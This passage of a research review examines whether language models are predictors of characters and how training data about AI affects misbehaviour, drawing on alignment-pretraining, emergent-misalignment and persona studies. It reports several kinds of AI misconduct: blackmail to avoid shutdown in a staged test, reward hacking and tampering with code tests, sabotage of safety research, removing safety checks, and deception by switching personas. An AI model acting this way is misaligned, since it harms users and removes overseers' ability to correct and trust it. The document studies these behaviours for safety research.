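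A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because half the formats reverse the order. The unfiltered model's 45 percent is close to that rate, and this model also had the strongest bias towards one position. Some of the gap between it and the filtered model may come from that bias rather than from training text about AI.

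The late bad examples are clearer evidence for Turner's hypothesis. They raised the rate to between 60 and 74 percent, well above chance, even on questions with no matching documents. Evidently, descriptions of misbehaving AI can make a model choose to misbehave when its prompt calls it an AI. The experiment gives weaker evidence that ordinary web text has this effect.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing AI text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model was poor at recognizing what was at stake because its training data contained almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The good examples often describe an AI that considers the bad action, then rejects it and explains why. On a separate test of ordinary personality traits, the filtered model stayed closer to chance than the others, as one would expect if it had learned little about how AIs behave.

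### What post-training changed

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the differences between the models but did not eliminate them. When the models were told that they were helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action on 34 percent of the matched questions, compared with 9 percent for the model with good examples throughout.

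Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read bad examples throughout its training made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered one, at 27 percent against 35. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. But models that read the bad examples only late in training did worse than the unfiltered model, at 45 and 46 percent, so timing matters as well as content. Before post-training, at the start of midtraining, the rate of bad choices also fell sharply in the model that read bad examples throughout, even though it was still reading them. Tice and colleagues could not explain why. They trained only one model for each set of data, so part of the pattern may be chance.

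Post-training led all three models trained on good examples to make more bad choices. The increase was slight for the model trained on those examples throughout, but much larger for the two trained on them only late. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests rather than deception or the pursuit of power. The good examples also reduced ability slightly, lowering the average score on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

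The questions measure which action a model picks from a list, and these models were too small for realistic tests of what they would do with tools over a long task. AI models wrote both the questions and the documents, and the documents covered the same situations as most of the questions. Results on the held-out questions show that the models did more than memorise answers, but those questions had the same writer and format as the rest. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which is now a large part of how developers train their strongest models.

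Tice and colleagues also tried two kinds of less closely matched documents: old novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kind AI companion added, and new stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both had much less effect than the matched documents. The researchers suggest this is because too much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because models of this size cannot apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions.

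### Attempts with larger models

Anthropic has had more success with stories. Its researchers had found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes used blackmail in a staged test. The model acted as an agent with access to company emails, which showed that it was about to be shut down and that the person responsible was having an affair. In May, Euronews (2026) quoted the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

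Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the evidence for this statement in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses. They think the model therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

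They then trained a base model on stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved less in the staged tests. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

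This shows that good descriptions can help, but not that bad ones caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues did not retrain the model without science fiction, and good stories might help regardless of what caused the problem. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports the company's best-known result, that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. This is even weaker evidence about the cause, because Anthropic changed several parts of its training in that period and trained Haiku 4.5 directly on scenarios similar to the test.

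Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. A commenter under *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a forum post welcoming the work, was not persuaded, because rewards for harmlessness push a model in the same direction as the documents. The commenter thought the original model had used blackmail to be helpful, so a better test would reward helpfulness or ability.

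OpenAI had published a test closer to this in March. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, one on the same number of their bad documents, and one on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

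The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three made better choices than the original models. The order did not hold on tests less like the documents. In conversation, both versions trained on the documents did at least as well as the one that was not. The version trained on good documents did better on a blackmail test, but the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. On tests with agents, such as whether a model cheats on an impossible coding task, the average scores did not differ significantly.

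OpenAI suggests that reading about misalignment of either kind may make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later. Tice and colleagues explain their surprising result in a similar way. OpenAI also warns that the documents might have made the models better at recognising tests, which would raise their scores without making them safer. OpenAI used only one collection of documents, and a different or larger one might have had more effect.

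The two companies' results are compatible. Documents about AI may have a lasting effect when later training reinforces them, and a much weaker one when later training is about something else. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the first possibility. Models were trained on documents about a written specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if their documents described different specifications. The documents seem to have influenced which values the models learned from the examples.

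A model can also accept what documents say without acting on it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this often start to misbehave in other ways too. The researchers tried to prevent this spread by using documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief even under hostile questioning, but its misbehaviour spread anyway. Stating the same idea in the prompts during training did prevent most of the spread. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples did not stop narrow bad training from making a model broadly misaligned.

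*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines the disagreement about post-training. It also cites evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations. That could be a problem for any collection of documents about what a good AI refuses to do.

### Conditioning on aligned AIs

Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world whose developers build AI by a comparatively safe method. This depends on the predictions the model already makes about such AI systems. Tice and colleagues instead changed a model's predictions about AI, so that a prompt that merely mentions an AI is more likely to elicit good behavior.

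A predictor that would dismiss a single announcement of success in its prompt has less reason to dismiss millions of documents spread through its training data. It could still learn only that AI systems behave well in documents of this particular style. That would be a reasonable way for a strict predictor to condition on those documents, and it may be one reason the effect faded in OpenAI's more distant tests.

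The objection that the user must already know roughly how to build a safe AI also applies to training documents. The experiments used dilemmas in which people could say which action was right. Nobody can write a document that shows the right behaviour in a situation people do not understand, and a predictor of superhuman AI would face many such situations. A malign AI waiting for its chance would also behave well in most of the scenes a document could describe.

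Kutasov and colleagues partly address the last difficulty by using stories that describe the character's reasons as well as its actions. They had found that, in chat training, examples in which the model only avoided the bad action reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that also discussed the model's values reduced it to about 3 percent. But an author can give a character any motive, and a model may write good reasons without acting on them.

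A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* argued that such training teaches only rough substitutes for human values. The author replied that pretraining already gives a model a huge amount of information about those values, so the documents only have to point to it. This reply works well for moral questions that people have discussed at length. It works less well for the technical question that worried Hubinger and colleagues, because human writing does not contain a proven method for making a powerful AI safe.

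### Avoiding AI authors or improving them

The 2023 proposal tries to keep models from predicting AI systems at all, while the work since then tries to improve the AI systems they predict. Both aim to reduce the same product:

chance of a bad AI author = P(author is an AI) × P(it is bad, if it is an AI)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model continuing a research report gives a 20 percent chance that the author is an AI, and that 10 percent of AI authors would be bad. The risk of a bad AI author is then 2 percent. Adding examples of good AI authors to the training data might reduce the share who are bad to 2 percent. If the extra documents also made AI authors seem more common, and raised the chance of an AI author to 50 percent, the risk would be 1 percent. Leaving the bad share at 10 percent and reducing the chance of an AI author to 5 percent would give a risk of 0.5 percent.

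For a chatbot, the first number is close to 1, since its developers have told it that it is an AI. That leaves only the second number to improve, which is the one Tice and colleagues' questions address. They did not test how often their models would attribute a text to an AI when the prompt did not mention one. Their results are therefore a reason to add good examples when training an assistant, but they provide little evidence about which data would best keep a base model predicting people.

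Removing text about AI is a particular problem for the 2023 proposal, whose main example is research on AI alignment. A model trained without text about deceptive AI would poorly predict the researchers who study it. A commenter under Turner's essay similarly argued that an AI cannot help to align more powerful systems without engaging with the ways they might fail. *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, a forum post by a supporter of adding good examples, predicts that very capable models will fill gaps in their knowledge anyway. It predicts that adding good examples will keep working for longer than removing text, though a more capable model would also gather more evidence during training that could outweigh them.

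Removing bad descriptions of AI brought little extra benefit over adding good ones alone. Before post-training, the filtered model with good examples throughout chose the bad action on 4 percent of the matched questions, compared with 9 percent for the unfiltered model with the same examples. After post-training, the filtered model chose it on 16 percent and the unfiltered model on 13 percent.

Another approach keeps descriptions of misaligned AI in the training data but tries to confine their effect. Edward James Young describes follow-up work in which a 120-billion-parameter model was trained on documents explaining that AI systems can be misaligned in a specially marked mode but are aligned outside it. The model learned to be misaligned only in that mode. This would preserve the knowledge researchers need, provided that only the marker can switch the mode on.

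## AI assistants as predicted characters

Hubinger and colleagues advised against training a model to act as an AI, because it would then predict what an AI would do. Developers train today's assistants to act as AIs. If an assistant is still a predictor, its safety depends on which character it predicts, but a well-chosen character may not be enough to make it safe if post-training has turned it into something else.

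### From base model to assistant

A base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant. A developer writes a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and the model continues it with the Assistant's next reply. Marks and colleagues describe an early version whose prompt contained fourteen conversations in which the Assistant had been helpful. Prompting the model in this way is ordinary conditioning. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives helpful replies without the long prompt. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgements of replies determine the reward.

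Hubinger and colleagues call the optimistic view of this process the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. It holds that the trained model is still a predictor, with a conditional built into its parameters. The rival view is that training produces an agent that chooses its outputs to get reward, possibly by deception. Developers could make a predictor safer by choosing a better conditional, but no choice of conditional would stop an agent from pursuing its goal.

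The hypothesis has some mathematical support. Hubinger and colleagues cite a proof by Korbak and colleagues that ideal reinforcement learning, with the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model, gives each reply *x* a probability of

trained(*x*) ∝ base(*x*) × exp( reward(*x*) / β )

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose a base model replies helpfully 1 percent of the time, and helpful replies earn a reward of 1 and others 0. The trained model replies helpfully 2.7 percent of the time if β is 1, 60 percent if β is 0.2, and 99.6 percent if β is 0.1. Among the helpful replies, the base model's relative probabilities stay the same. Without a penalty, only the replies with the highest reward survive, however unlikely the base model found them.

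In practice, models trained by reward often keep giving one kind of successful answer, whereas the formula would preserve variety. Hubinger and colleagues think this narrowing might even make models safer, because a base model spreads its probability so widely that it sometimes writes things no human would.

They describe two ways in which training could produce an agent instead of a model that predicts a character. First, training might let the machinery that predicts people's plans control the output, and discard the rest of the predicted person. Second, a trained model has to store the conditional, which specifies the character to predict, in its parameters, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside. If the conditional is complicated, storing it might take more space than storing a deceptive agent's simple goal. Mixing pretraining text into the later training could help against the first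 problem, since the model would still have to predict all kinds of writers.

Hubinger and colleagues considered the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Even if it is true, developers may not get the conditional they wanted, because "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can earn the same reward.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues named the optimistic view the persona selection model and collected the evidence for it. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that post-training then refines its simulation of one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character. It makes sense to discuss Hamlet's motives even though he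 is not real and does not share them with Shakespeare.

On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. An example in which the Assistant gives a certain reply makes characters who would have given that reply more probable:

P(character | replies) ∝ P(character) × P(replies | requests, character)

Training a model on one habit should therefore also teach it other traits that tend to accompany that habit. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then also said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. A model can also learn about the Assistant from statements describing it. One model was trained on many versions of a sentence saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin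 doing so.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

The best-known result of this kind is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, extended the experiment to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 requests in each field. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made o3-mini, a reasoning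 model, broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained versions sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Of about 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions better behaved. Absurdly wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction and led to more satirical answers than subtly wrong advice did, as one would expect if the model were inferring who gives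 such advice.

A good predictor has reason to infer malice rather than carelessness from 6,000 flawed programs in a row, even if careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones and write most insecure code. A programmer who left a hole in nine programs out of ten would have about a 1 in 10²⁷⁴ chance of such a run, while a saboteur would produce one every time. Wang and colleagues' tests with real human mistakes also fit this reasoning. Training on vulnerable code from public projects, or on people's wrong answers in mathematics, caused almost no misalignment in GPT-4o as long as the model remained coherent. The theory still has a weakness. If the training had made models merely careless, the persona selection model could have explained that too, and it has mostly explained results that were already known.

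### What cheating on code teaches

Developers are unlikely to deliberately train a model to commit sabotage, but they can easily reward cheating by accident. Marks and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. They explain that a model trained to cheat also infers what sort of person cheats, perhaps a subversive or malicious one, and gives the Assistant that person's other traits.

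Wang and colleagues found a milder effect. They studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to tamper with the tests that checked its code, because its grader did not detect the tampering. By the end of training it cheated about 80 percent of the time, while a copy with a stricter grader almost never did. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of similar cheating. None of these models gave a malicious answer on the main test. But both cheating models more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they did not have and removed safety checks that blocked a task. The toxic persona feature was also more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in a version trained on honest solutions. The two companies used different models and training, so the comparison does not show why Claude changed more.

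The strongest support for the explanation comes from changing the training prompts. When Anthropic's researchers explicitly asked Claude to cheat during training, it still learned to cheat but no longer expressed a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for insecure code likewise prevents training on that code from causing broad misalignment. A model that writes insecure code on request is only following instructions, so the code is little evidence about its character. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

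Broad misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that when a model had been trained on insecure code, further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1 percent. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5 percent, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than after training on the secure examples.

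### Signs of older characters in the Assistant

If the Assistant grew out of characters in the training text, traces of them should remain. Marks and colleagues give several examples of behavior that developers had no obvious reason to reward. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon and reasoned worse when it did.

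Studies of models' internals also support this view. Marks and colleagues cite research by Lu and colleagues that found a direction in models' activations, the "Assistant Axis", which tracks how strongly a model is acting as the Assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it represents helpful human characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes finding the internal pattern behind broad misalignment before training a misaligned model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates features linked to misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

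Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased. Features that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would mostly find the old ones.

Some model behaviour does not seem to fit any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out the sum correctly, answered no, and then corrected itself. Certain nonsense strings can make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to an author who lacks the skill to write the intended character, or who has conflicting ideas about it. This explanation is reasonable for each case, but a theory is hard to refute if every odd result can be attributed to poor execution.

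### Other explanations for broad misalignment

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow training simply erodes a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence that this isn't the full explanation. When they repeated the experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge, concluding that narrow training does not switch a model to a generally evil persona. Li and colleagues asked misaligned models 822 questions and measured how far each question lay from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. Answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When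 they rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness.

Their results rule out a complete switch but are compatible with conditioning. A predictor fine-tuned on thousands of bad medical answers has learned most about whoever answers such questions, and less about who writes a poem or a translation, so its predictions should change most for similar requests. An instruction to be evil covers the whole conversation, so there is no reason to expect its effect to be weaker for some requests than for others. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on examples, so the pattern may differ under reinforcement learning.

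*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) proposes an explanation of when training uses an existing character. In one family of models, fine-tuning a small number of parameters on insecure code activated the misaligned persona, because that was the easiest way to fit the data. Full fine-tuning on the same code moved the model away from the persona, because the model had enough capacity to learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code without it.

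Narrow training may also damage a model's ability to portray characters at all. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They scored the answers to open questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
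|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

They then had each model play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each person. GPT-4o originally chose the most extreme ratings 19 percent of the time. This rose to 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. The models also gave less consistent answers when they repeated a question as the same person. Their scores on a test of general knowledge did not clearly fall.

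Even harmless fine-tuning made the answers much less consistent, so a developer who fine-tunes a predictor for one purpose may get cruder predictions of people in general. That would be a problem for the proposal to predict humans, which needs a model that can portray a particular researcher accurately.

### Whether anything stands behind the character

If the persona selection model were complete, giving the Assistant good intentions would be enough to make an assistant safe. Marks and colleagues are unsure that it is complete and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the language model is a neutral simulation, like an operating system running a program, and all goals belong to the characters. At the other, the language model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Researchers call this creature a "shoggoth", after a fictional monster.

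An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer questions about them as Bob. Neither character would be lying, since Bob does not know the answers and Alice is never asked, but the system as a whole would deceive its users. Alternatively, the model might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, even though nothing in the Assistant's present character suggests this.

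Marks and colleagues tested what post-trained models write outside the Assistant's replies. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. A model with strong goals of its own would have less reason to do this.

Another test gave a different result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message that promised a pleasant probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many variants, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave both results about equal chances. A strict predictor should have no preference about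 how a coin lands in a user's message. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences. They conclude that, either way, a post-trained model is not purely a predictor.

Post-trained models respond differently to their own text, which also suggests that the Assistant is not just one role among many. Asvin G. and Lindsey had a model write as one of eight characters and then read the text as the same character or another. It was more certain when the two characters matched, and most certain when both were the default Assistant. They interpret their results as a shift from simulating a character towards acting as one, but they tested only simple conversations. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports which texts a model claimed as its own while playing a pirate or a dragon. The best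 predictor was how surprising the text was to that character compared with how surprising it was to the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues expect models to reuse characters they have already learned because this is an easy way to fit post-training data, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They accept that longer post-training could weaken this tendency. Programs have learned to play superhuman chess from reward alone, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without a character. Developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory becoming worse at predicting behaviour, though this is an informal impression that covers only one year.

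### A human helper or an AI from fiction

Some evidence suggests that the Assistant is mostly a human-like professional. On the Assistant Axis, it lies close to helpful human experts. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters took on traits of the characters they resembled, even though the stories gave no direct information about the Assistant.

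Other evidence suggests that the Assistant character draws on AI systems in fiction. Features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active when a model writes as the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the standard example in stories of AI takeover. Claude's post-training probably did not reward an interest in paperclips.

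These findings are consistent if the character is a mixture and different situations bring out different parts of it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as a patchwork of many speakers, which may have inherited values that nobody intended. An ordinary request for help may bring out the professional, while a prompt about secret goals may bring out the fictional machine. If so, writing about AI in the training data would matter most for prompts of the latter kind.

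An AI assistant's character draws partly on people, but its resemblance to them is limited. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models chose goals differently from people, and that telling them to act as human participants barely reduced the difference. The proposal to predict humans relies on readers' long experience of human writers. That experience is a less reliable guide to a character drawn from both people and fictional machines, which may respond like a colleague in one conversation but unlike any person in the next.

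### An assistant that says it is human

A developer could avoid predicting an AI by having the model predict a helpful human instead. But if a user asks this assistant whether it is a person, it will say yes, which accurately predicts a person's answer but misleads the user. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a real drawback, since assistants are an important use of language models and people need to know what they are talking to. They note that a ban on impersonating humans without making this clear to users had been suggested for the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal.

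They suggest two fixes. In the first, the model predicts a human who is pretending to be an AI. Like Bill Gates in the imagined interview, that human might realise that a machine is predicting them. The pretence might also make the character less honest. Using the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues expect that training an assistant to say it does not know its confidential instructions, instead of saying that it cannot share them, would make the character more willing to lie. By the same reasoning, a character who misstates what they are in every conversation may learn to mislead users about other things.

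In the second patch, one model predicts a human's answer and another rewrites it as if an AI had given it. People could do both jobs, so both models could still be predicting humans. But the rewriter can't always make the answer true. Suppose the predicted human is a doctor who recommends a treatment because it worked for dozens of their patients. Changing "I am a doctor" to "I am an AI" leaves a claim about patients who never existed, and deleting that claim removes the reason for the recommendation.

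Hubinger and colleagues warn that either patch could backfire. A capable assistant is unlikely to really be a human playing an AI, or a human whose words pass through a translator, so the predictor may attribute the text to an actual AI. An assistant that works only by predicting some human may also be easier to manipulate into breaking its rules. In the worst case, post-training has produced an agent rather than a predictor. Training it to say it is human would then teach it to lie about itself, and could leave it less aligned than if developers had let it say it was an AI.

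## Using predicted humans for work at and beyond human level

Even a predictor that always wrote as a trustworthy person, and never as an AI, could do only what people can do. Hubinger and colleagues see this as the main reason their proposal might be less competitive than other ways of using a powerful model.

### The human ceiling

The proposed limit is any task that a group of very capable people could complete under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. This is well above what one person can do. A hundred good researchers working for five years would put in 500 years of work, and a user could read their report in an afternoon.

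The method stops at the limit of what a human society could produce because of how a predictor infers authorship. If no human society could have produced what the user asks for, the predictor has to attribute it to an AI, whatever else the prompt contains. Without special care, requests become unsafe once they exceed what an ordinary person could do. Careful conditionals raise that threshold towards the limit for a human society, but not past it.

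Hubinger and colleagues therefore offered the method as a temporary solution. They hoped the first language models able to transform the world would have abilities below the ceiling, and that people could use those abilities to align the next models, which would be above it. For this to work, predicted humans have to do something that real people could not do in time by themselves.

Alignment research is the main candidate, and it could start modestly. A user could have the model predict a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Researchers do much better work on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of best days would be valuable. Developers could also have the model predict the news after they release a new AI. A forecast of disaster could persuade them not to release it, but good news would be weak evidence that the AI is safe, because the AI might have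 faked it.

Other people's behaviour is a harder problem. Trying a dangerous prompt takes almost no resources compared with training a model, so one careful team cannot make the method safe for everyone. Even a member of that team might ask the model about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity and get text from a malign AI. A government could ask the model about a world in which war had prevented advanced AI, then copy the weapons that people developed there. A model that can predict alignment researchers can also predict researchers who make AI more powerful, and using it that way would leave less time to use the alignment research.

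### Human ways of dividing up a task

To get work near the ceiling, a user would almost certainly need the model to reason step by step. A model does limited computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation for a hard problem. The steps also make it more likely that the predicted author is a good reasoner. Hubinger and colleagues point out that neither benefit requires an AI author. They want the model to predict a human's reasoning, because excellent reasoning will increasingly be evidence of an AI author as AI systems overtake people.

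However, the best way for a model to divide up a task may differ from a human's. A lawyer checking a long contract for contradictions takes notes on each section because nobody can keep the whole contract in mind. A model might compare all the clauses at once but need to write out a sum that the lawyer would do mentally. If it copies the lawyer's working notes, it will write unnecessary notes on each section and leave out the arithmetic steps it needs.

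Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem and offer two partial solutions. The user could condition on a person with the same strengths and weaknesses as the model, but a lawyer who can take in a whole contract at a glance sounds like an AI, and the predictor may infer that the lawyer is one. Or the user could have the predicted person divide up the task for an AI to carry out, which keeps the predicted author human but puts AI systems in the predicted world.

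They worry less about predictors using capacity on trivial details. Pretraining penalizes a model for guessing the wrong synonym as well as the wrong argument. But the details are comparatively easy to learn, so larger models should use more of their capacity on the substance. A user can also specify the style and format in the prompt, which leaves fewer details to guess.

Training a model by rewarding correct final answers strengthens whatever intermediate steps help it reach them, whether or not a person would have taken those steps. A predictor of humans has to compete with systems trained this way.

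### Models at the end of 2026

The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the time horizon was about one hour. It is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

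Five years of one person's work is about 10,000 hours. Starting from 27 hours, the time horizon would have to double about 8.5 times to reach that, which would take a little over two and a half years at the current rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move the date by only about four months. The estimate depends more on whether the trend continues and whether the tasks resemble real work.

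Results from real work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures imply a time horizon of a few hours at most. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

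This is partly because METR's main tasks have answers that a program can check. METR also tested models on some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they did worse on these. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

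AI systems already affect how fast their successors arrive. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

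Real models' abilities are much less even than in the 2023 paper, which treats ability as a single level that rises past the human ceiling at some point. Models may already be above the ceiling in parts of mathematics, as this autumn's proofs suggest, but still below an ordinary expert at designing a useful test. So there may never be a period when models are useful for alignment research but below the ceiling at everything else.

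### Where the abilities come from

Hubinger and colleagues observed that developers spent most of their computation on pretraining, and the plan also relied on their guess that later training mainly directed abilities a model already had. If so, a user who carefully conditioned a base model could get almost everything from it that anyone else could, up to the human ceiling.

OpenAI has since published the pretraining penalties of its successive models, expressed as log-perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and tested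 the models on a small amount of text.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines several measures of AI ability and finds that progress sped up on three. These mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

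Reward training may only make existing abilities more reliable, rather than create new ones. A base model might already solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, and training might make it succeed every time. But users need that reliability. If only reward training can provide it, a carefully prompted base model will fall behind, and the better system may no longer be a predictor. This undermines the expectation that predicted humans could match other systems up to the ceiling.

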